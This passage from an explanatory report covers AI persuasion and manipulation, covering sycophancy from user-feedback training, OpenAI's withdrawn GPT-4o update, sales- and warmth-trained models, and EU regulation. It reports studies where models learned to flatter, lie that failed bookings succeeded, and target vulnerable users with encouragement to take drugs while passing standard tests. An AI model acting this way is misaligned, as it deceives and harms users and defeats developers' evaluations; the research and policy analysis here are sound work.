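The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Matz and colleagues tailored short advertisements to personality and mostly asked people what they thought of the ads, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues tailored conversations to opinions and demographics and measured whether people changed their minds. A chatbot can already respond to what someone has just said, so a profile of that person may add less. After an earlier study found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographics, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) wrote in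 *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that a benefit might well appear with better models or different methods.

More recent studies have not settled whether personalising a message makes it more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) reported that the model out-argued human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. Emotion AI often misreads people, and a seller who tailors a message to a mistaken reading may do worse than one who doesn't tailor it at all. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies still give everyone the same message.

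None of that research tailored messages to what someone was feeling at the time. In November, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations in which they argued with a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. In one of the first two, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size, and people rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale than in the other. The researchers then told them about the sensors and repeated the comparison in the last two conversations, where the difference fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Overall, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of conversations with sensing and 26 per cent of those without.

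These effects are far larger than those in the bigger studies and come from only 24 participants, which is a reason for caution. The disclosure always came halfway through, so people may have grown tired of the chatbot by then. When the chatbot received the body signals, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Those instructions could have made it more persuasive even if the signals themselves were useless. It asked fewer questions in these conversations, which may have made it sound more confident.

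Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the instructions the same and sometimes sending the chatbot another participant's heartbeat data. If the chatbot persuaded people just as well with the wrong data, that would suggest that reading their heartbeats hadn't made it more persuasive.

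## Models trained for warmth, approval or sales

The chatbots that promoted books and investment funds did so because researchers had told them to. A model can also learn manipulative habits that nobody asked for if its developer rewards it for something that manipulation improves, such as sales or good ratings. These habits work only if the model understands people fairly well.

### How well models understand feelings

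In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five standard tests of emotional intelligence. Questions in such tests describe a situation and ask, for example, what someone in it probably feels. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. The human figure came from the studies that first validated the tests, so people and models did not take them under the same conditions. The models may also have seen similar questions in training. Memory is a weaker explanation for the results of the second half of the study, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests. In trials with 467 people, the new versions were about as hard as the originals.

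These tests measure cognitive empathy, and the models worked from written descriptions. Inferring emotions from text is much easier than judging a caller's mood from her voice. Someone who types her worries to a chatbot gives it the kind of evidence it handles best.

In 2025, Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht reported that outside readers found AI replies to personal stories more compassionate than replies from trained crisis responders, even when they knew which were which. But in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues found that people rated AI-written replies as more empathic and supportive when told that a person had written them than when told that AI had.

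### How a reward can spread flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three stages in ChatGPT's training. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it on ideal answers written by people or by other models. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and OpenAI scores them and updates the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

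Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they should leave their jobs to sell candles, and their own figures show that they would lose money. The chatbot gives 800 of them an accurate answer and flatters the other 200. Users give a thumbs-up to 40 per cent of the accurate answers (320) and 60 per cent of the flattering ones (120). The developer then trains the next version to imitate these 440 approved answers. Flattery makes up 27 per cent of them, so the new version will flatter that share of people, up from 20 per cent. If the ratings stay the same, the share rises to 36 per cent in the second round of training, 46 per cent in the third and 94 per cent by the tenth.

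Nobody in this example wanted flattery, and most of the answers that users approved in the first round were accurate. The result would still be manipulation under Klenk's account, because the flattering answers spread by earning approval, whether or not they gave Priya a reason to leave her job.

A second reward can prevent this. If software checked the answers against Priya's figures and rejected half of the flattering ones, 60 would remain among 380 approved answers, and the share of flattery would fall to 16 per cent. If it caught only a quarter, 90 would remain among 410, and the share would rise to 22 per cent. A modest change in the balance between the two rewards can therefore determine whether training makes a model more or less honest.

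### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Something like this probably happened to ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using it each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

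The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

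OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. User approval was a weak check because OpenAI had just trained the model to win it, so the model could have passed by being flattering rather than helpful.

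OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. Paying users could still choose GPT-4o for some time after newer models arrived. Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

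### Learning whom to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had described the danger of training on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few, whom the researchers described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to go ahead. Even when these were only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to identify them from their background and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. It did this even when the background did not say they were gullible.

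In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect because a friend might ask the same thing.

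Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the targeting. After training with 2 per cent susceptible users, the therapy model scored the same on these tests as before, because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety training improved the scores but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. This gap is more serious than the one OpenAI found in its own tests, because a company could get a good result on a sycophancy test and still have a model that harms its most vulnerable users.

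Williams and colleagues invented the users and decided what those users would reward, so the experiment can't show that 2 per cent of real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers reply that their argument requires only a small minority to give this kind of feedback, and that anyone can be deceived about things they can't see, such as a failed booking. They got similar results with larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead real evaluators about facts and code, although the stakes were lower.

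Meta has since tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji from users. They then used its predictions as a reward in training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions, each on at least a million user prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the version trained without the heart reward. People give hearts to only about one message in 1,000, so the rise amounts to roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

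The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly, and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. It also began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so training rewarded the chatbot for saying a fond goodbye. This chatbot used emotion to bring the goodbye forward, whereas companion apps that profit from longer conversations use it to delay one. In both cases the chatbot's affection reflected what the company measured more than anything users had said.

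Meta's results show that real feedback can change a model in ways its developers did not intend. A cheerful goodbye does little harm, and the results contain nothing like the therapy chatbot's behaviour. Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes because they were looking for side effects and the phrase was easy to count. A chatbot that encouraged one user in 50 to do something reckless would be much harder to find by reading a sample of its replies.

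### Training on sales

A company that sells through AI can use sales as the training reward. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pitches for electronic goods based on Amazon's product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two pitches for each product. The researchers then trained the models to imitate the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

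| | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, trained on comments too | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, trained on comments too | 50.5% | 1.27% |

One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama's training. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase. The share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more in every 1,000. That is a small problem for one shop, but a marketplace that generated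 a million pitches would publish about 3,200 more misleading ones without any employee having decided to mislead anybody.

These results don't show that deception wins sales. Fewer than three in 100 of Llama's pitches misrepresented the product, so those pitches can't account for most of a six-point gain. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, but its pitches hardly won any more often. Perhaps customers preferred specific, confident descriptions, and a model that learns to write them will sometimes invent details when it lacks facts. A seller could keep the better writing and fix this problem by checking every claim against the product description.

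The gain with simulated customers carried over to people. When El and Zou showed human participants pairs of pitches written by Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. The researchers ran similar experiments on election messages and social media posts. Training to win an audience increased harmful content in most of their tests, but not all. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, while in Llama's it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

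### Training for warmth

A developer can also change a model's manner without rewarding it for any result. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the facts unchanged. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself, and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

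The original models got 4 to 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions made more mistakes, especially when the researchers added a line in which the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
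| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average of 7.4 for plain questions. In one example, a user writes that she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one offers sympathy and tells her she is right. Medical errors could do serious damage. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, cites the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models dismiss it, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

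Accuracy fell most for sad users, who are also most likely to want a warm reply. Nobody trained these models to sell anything or to keep people talking. Their agreement with a false belief is sycophancy, and it can cause outcome harm if someone acts on it. It is less clearly manipulation, because the models learned a style and were not rewarded for using agreement to achieve a goal. A company that kept a warm model because its users stayed longer would give that agreement a purpose.

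Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a company that relied on such tests would see little sign of a problem. The researchers then trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, which suggests that warmth, rather than the extra training itself, caused the errors.

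### Whether warmth was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that conclusion. They built a larger set of conversations from the same source and trained three small models on warm rewrites of the replies and, separately, on the original replies. Training on the originals reduced accuracy just as much. On a test of common falsehoods, Llama's accuracy fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either kind of training. On school mathematics, a DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 59 with the warm replies and to 55 with the originals. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long, casual conversations used in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

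They then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Warm training of this kind did not change the Llama and DeepSeek models' scores on general knowledge and common falsehoods. However, all three models became less honest, by between 9 and 23 points, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it believes. They were more honest when the training varied the tone by subject, with warmth for emotional support and directness for mathematics. In a single preliminary run, rewarding a model for empathy also made it less honest and worse at recalling facts. Overall, the link between warmth and factual errors appears weaker in this study than in the *Nature* one.

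The two studies may disagree partly because their models differed in size. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, and small models forget more when they learn something new, as Llama-8b did in the *Nature* study. The cold training used larger models, which may have been better at changing their style without losing knowledge. Researchers could settle the question by training separate copies of one large model on warm, cold and unaltered versions of the same conversations, then asking each copy questions from sad users who hold false beliefs.

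The definition of warmth matters too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* study, includes the instructions for the warm rewrites. GPT-4o was told to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to validate the user's feelings. A model trained on thousands of replies that validate feelings may start validating beliefs as well. Shi and colleagues also found that the study's automatic warmth score matched people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Human raters did confirm that the trained models seemed warmer, but a reply may seem warm without being empathetic.

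Other training methods may let developers avoid at least part of the trade-off. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that made every model tested warmer and safer, but modestly reduced general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that other methods may work, and suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They doubt that many makers of companion apps will use such methods, because simple retraining like theirs is cheap and easy.

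### Flattery learned from examples

Rewards may also contribute less to sycophancy than is often assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They ran three sycophancy tests on every copy, giving nine comparisons. Training on human or AI preferences raised sycophancy in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before this stage, the models had already learned from example answers and were, on average, about as sycophantic as the finished versions.

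Training on the example answers had a large effect on advice about personal problems. On a test of whether a model protects the user's self-image, for instance by avoiding direct criticism, OLMo 3 scored 53 per cent before this training and 84 per cent after it. Preference training then added only four points. This shifts some responsibility from users who enjoy praise to the developers who choose the examples.

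The study doesn't rule out approval as a cause. Many of the example answers came from larger models that had themselves been through preference training, so the small models may have inherited its effects. In all three models, the answers that the preference data marked as better also leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. The developers used prepared sets of comparisons, whereas OpenAI and Meta used ratings from people in the middle of real conversations. GPT-4o had already been through all the usual training stages when an update made it noticeably more sycophantic within days. The most likely explanation is that models learn a good deal of flattery from examples, and that a reward for approval can add to it or bring it out.

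### What developers test for

OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. The GPT-5 system card, a safety report released with the model in August 2025, reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. In a sample of real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It has also become more open about updates. It did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, but when it changed ChatGPT's default models in August 2026, it published a separate safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

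Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its newest models were much less sycophantic than an earlier one. In a harder test, it had the models take over real conversations that had already gone wrong. The models corrected course in only 10 to 37 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Anthropic put this down to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, which is close to what the *Nature* study found. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* that OpenAI's reports leave out many things that Anthropic's include, which makes the companies hard to compare.

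Companies also differ in how seriously they treat the risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its system for managing the most severe risks, in the same month as the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models under that framework for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

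Some of the newest tests examine the motive behind approval-seeking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which is a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning could reveal that a model aims to please its graders, but only if the model writes it down. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model's written reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. A few days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

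A model can treat a few people badly without much effect on its average sycophancy score. To check for this, a developer could send the same question twice, once with a background that suggests a confident user and once with signs that the user is lonely, sad or easily led. The tone of the two replies may reasonably differ. If the facts, warnings or recommended action also differ, and the difference grows after training on user feedback, the model has probably started to learn which users it can influence. The developer should draw the backgrounds from real conversations of the kind used in training, because a model may respond to cues that nobody would think to put in a test.

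## How European law draws the line, with the United States and Britain for contrast

Developers can choose whether to test a model for manipulation, but the European Union bans some manipulative systems. Article 5 of its Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits eight practices. Three of the bans cover manipulative techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and the inference of emotions at work and in education. These three took effect on 2 February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

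Two days later the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets each ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Manipulation that causes significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation only when four conditions hold together:

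1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them, to another person or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

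The European Commission says manipulative techniques aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting their biases, psychological weaknesses or situation. Its examples include background sound that makes users anxious and highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. Its examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, or drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. The book-selling chatbots did something close to this when they gave rival books flat, forgettable descriptions.

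For legal purposes, this reading settles two questions that divide philosophers. The ban covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, whereas Susser and his co-authors hold that manipulation must be hidden. It also covers manipulation that nobody intended. A model may learn to manipulate from its training data or by gaming human feedback. The latter happened when Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot on simulated users' ratings.

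The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. A company in OpenAI's position after the GPT-4o update could point out that it withdrew the model within days, but its pre-release tests would be harder to defend because none of them tracked sycophancy.

The harm condition excludes far more cases than the others. A regulator must show what El-Sayed and colleagues call outcome harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, because process harm alone is not enough. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and the Act's preamble includes harm that builds up over time. Under the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

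Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. It covers exploiting that vulnerability even without a manipulative technique, but it still requires the distortion of behaviour and the significant harm. Someone deep in debt could qualify. Loneliness does not, in the Commission's view, because anyone can be lonely and it is not a social or economic situation. A lonely adult whose companion app sends her pleading messages would therefore have to rely on the general ban on manipulation, though a 14-year-old could use Article 5(1)(b) because of his age.

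### Emotions at work and in school

Article 5(1)(f), by contrast, bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, even if there is no manipulation or harm. An employer who uses a banned system breaks the law whether the aim is to help staff or discipline them. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that the science is unreliable and that workers and students have much less power than the institutions that would score them.

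The ban covers only inferences from biometric data. Under the Commission's guidelines, this includes a person's voice, face, posture and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of what they write. A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, though it may track its customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope with difficult callers. Concluding that somebody is happy counts as inferring an emotion, but merely noticing that she is smiling does not. A system that detects a sleepy driver also falls outside the ban, because tiredness, like pain, is a physical state.

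If Grace's call centre were in Lyon instead of Leeds, the ban would help her only a little. She lost 12 points because of her accent, 6 of them for her tone, which her employer would have to stop scoring. She would still lose the other 6, which came from a misheard apology in a transcript, because checking a transcript for required phrases doesn't infer emotion from anyone's voice. The customer's closing mood could also still count towards her score.

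The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The Commission says employers may not use them to monitor general stress or to detect burnout or depression at work. That rules out burnout alerts based on employees' faces or voices, even alerts that go to the employee first. An employer could still look for burnout in the wording of chat messages, which may be just as intrusive.

Schools face the same rule. In the Commission's view, software that infers pupils' interest or attention from biometric data is illegal, so a European school could not use the Hangzhou cameras in its classrooms. A learner may use an emotion-reading language app at home, but a school may not require her to use it. A school could use a version of AutoTutor that inferred confusion from what students typed, but not the version that also tracked their faces and posture.

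Because the rule ignores purpose, it treats a tutor built to help struggling beginners like a camera that ranks classes by how alert they look. This drawback seems minor so far, since the best evidence for such a tutor comes from one small experiment and a current language model can learn a lot from text alone. It would become more serious if a larger trial showed that reading faces helped children learn.

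### The cases under Article 5

The table treats each case as if it had happened in the EU. The entries are judgements, because no court has ruled on these facts.

| Case | Manipulation or exploitation ban | Emotion ban |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an agent's tone of voice | Unlikely to apply | Applies |
| Scoring staff chat messages | Unlikely to apply | Does not apply: text only |
| Scoring callers' voices | Applies only if the scores help to manipulate them harmfully | Does not apply: customers |
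| Classroom cameras that score expressions | Unlikely to apply | Applies |
| Chatbot that secretly promotes books | Unlikely to apply: the harm is too small | Does not apply |
| Companion that pleads with a user not to leave | Depends on how badly it harms the user | Does not apply |
| Investment chatbot with a hidden goal | Could apply if people lost substantial savings | Does not apply |
| Therapy chatbot that encourages drug use | Probably applies | Does not apply |
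| Debt collector that threatens to tell colleagues | Could apply, since it exploits an economic situation | Does not apply |

A lawyer can usually decide whether the emotion ban applies from what data the system uses and where it is used. The manipulation bans are much harder to apply because a regulator needs evidence of what would have happened without the system. Salvi and colleagues had that evidence for the book chatbots, but to get it for a real shop, a regulator would need access to the shop's instructions and sales data.

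### High-risk systems and enforcement so far

Systems that escape the bans may still be subject to other rules. The American law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that ordinary chatbots have minimal obligations under the Act unless they manipulate people, and that emotion recognition is "high risk" but otherwise permitted. The high-risk category also includes software that monitors and evaluates workers, so it would cover a system that scored Grace from a transcript. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

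The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and education. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* still listed the change as under deliberation on 7 May 2026. The original date holds for any duty that legislators did not postpone in time. The Act's transparency rules also start on 2 August 2026. Under these rules, chatbots must make clear that they are AI, and companies that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it.

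National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans. Member states had to appoint them by August 2025, and anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to one. But the penalties that bear most directly on emotional AI in Europe have come from data protection authorities. Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank in 2022, and Italy's fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025. Neither had to find that the software had manipulated anyone. The Italian authority objected that Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no effective way of checking their ages.

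### Small losses for many people

A large shop could use a manipulative chatbot without seriously harming any single customer. Suppose ten million people use a shopping assistant that secretly promotes sponsored products, and it changes the choices of 344 in every 1,000, as in the book experiment. If each of those 3.44 million people gets something worth €2 less to them than what they would otherwise have chosen, they lose €6.9 million in total.

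A regulator could argue that this counts as significant harm, because Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to a "group of persons". The argument is weaker under Article 5(1)(b), which mentions only harm to a person. The shop would probably win, since the European Commission also says that the bans should be "interpreted narrowly" because violations interfere most with the freedoms of others and carry the highest fines.

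A high threshold makes sense because without one, every pushy sales bot could face a 7 per cent fine, and courts would have to decide which ordinary advertisements impair an informed decision. Lawmakers left smaller harms to consumer law. The test under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise take, and it does not require serious harm. Under that test, the shop is already breaking the law by hiding the sponsorship.

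But the directive has not stopped such practices from spreading. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a statement from the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites a 2022 study for the Commission in which 97 per cent of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers had at least one dark pattern. Authorities often have to prove that each practice is unfair, which takes time and money even when the law supports them.

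### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* to deal with practices of this kind. It would replace the 2005 directive, which each of the 27 member states had to write into its own law, with a regulation that applies directly. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal and may change it heavily. The final rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

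*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is roughly €30 a year for each of about 450 million people. Hardly anyone would call a €30 loss significant in the AI Act's sense, which is a strong argument for a second law with a lower threshold.

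Article 10, the general ban, would stop traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that other EU laws address. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) had argued in May that that rule was too narrow to prevent harmful design. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface.

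The proposal also extends the blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns. They include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal adds fake notifications, deliberately making refusal complicated, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could lengthen the list of dark patterns without a new law.

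If the bank assistant invents a deadline to sell insurance to an anxious caller, it breaks a rule that has been on the EU's blacklist since 2005. If the deadline is real and the assistant dwells on it because she sounded anxious, no entry clearly fits, and an authority would have to argue that the bank manipulated her. A blacklist works best against tricks that look the same every time. A language model can produce a new trick for each customer, so the general ban matters more for chatbots than for websites with fixed buttons.

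Companion apps could also come under the new rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". An app that keeps Tom talking when he wants to sleep could therefore be acting unfairly even though he buys nothing. The blacklist entry on repeated attempts might cover a companion that pleads after every goodbye, but it might not cover a single promise of "one more thing", the tactic that kept people talking longest.

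Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users switch them off. That would help a Duolingo user who is tired of her streak, but it is less obvious what a companion app would switch off, because the same model produces its persuasive replies and the rest of the conversation.

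### Profiles, prices and shopping agents

The proposal's limits on personalisation are narrower than its ban on manipulative interfaces. Article 12 would prohibit advertising based on profiling when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. A record that a customer sounded sad would not always count as health data, so a shop could probably still use it to choose an advertisement. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Article 13 would prohibit personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm when the trader knows that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

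Articles 26 and 27 concern software that makes contracts for people. Under Article 26, a consumer using a shopping agent for the first time would choose whether to confirm every purchase, none, or only some, such as those above a certain price. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, highlights a clause on conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen not to confirm any purchases.

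This is stronger than a label, because the purchase cannot go ahead until the consumer approves it. It also gives providers a reason to refuse commissions, since only an agent without conflicts could buy things unattended. But disclosure did little to protect people in the book experiment, and an agent that must ask for approval can still describe the sponsored product more warmly than its rivals. Because the clause covers money that the provider receives, it would not stop a seller from influencing the agent with a well-chosen sentence in a product description. Financial services fall outside Article 26, so the bank's insurance assistant would not have to follow it.

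In certain cross-border cases, the Commission itself could fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. This power depends on a separate enforcement reform (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*). In cases that national authorities coordinate, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries concerned.

### What critics say

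BEUC supports the proposal, and so do the researchers quoted by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *Digitalregeln*, provided that authorities enforce it consistently. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist but thinks the proposal leaves too much work to users. She mainly criticises the off switch in Article 17. The Commission considered turning addictive features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Yet 58 per cent of the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to stay off until users chose them.

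She fears a repeat of the cookie banner, in which companies made refusing tracking so tedious that people came to blame the law. Ströbele Romero (2026) raises the same concern in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. The concern is fair because most people leave default settings alone, and those who use an app compulsively may be the least likely to look for the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies could cite the switch as a defence for features that are manipulative in themselves.

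Technology companies object to the proposal for other reasons. Before it appeared, Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already dealt with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The industry association CCIA Europe argues that authorities have yet to enforce the current rules consistently, and that several of them would now oversee the same chatbots and agents under different laws (Peters, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, 2026). It also warns that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to turn on two-step login. Retail associations likewise want better enforcement and no unnecessary burdens on businesses that already comply (EUbusiness, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

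An exception for security messages would solve the problem with reminders, which is one of drafting. The complaint about overlap is stronger. If a companion app manipulates a teenager, the authorities for AI, consumer protection and data protection could all claim the case, and each might wait for another to act. But a blacklist is meant to make cases easier to prove, so lax enforcement is a poor argument against having one.

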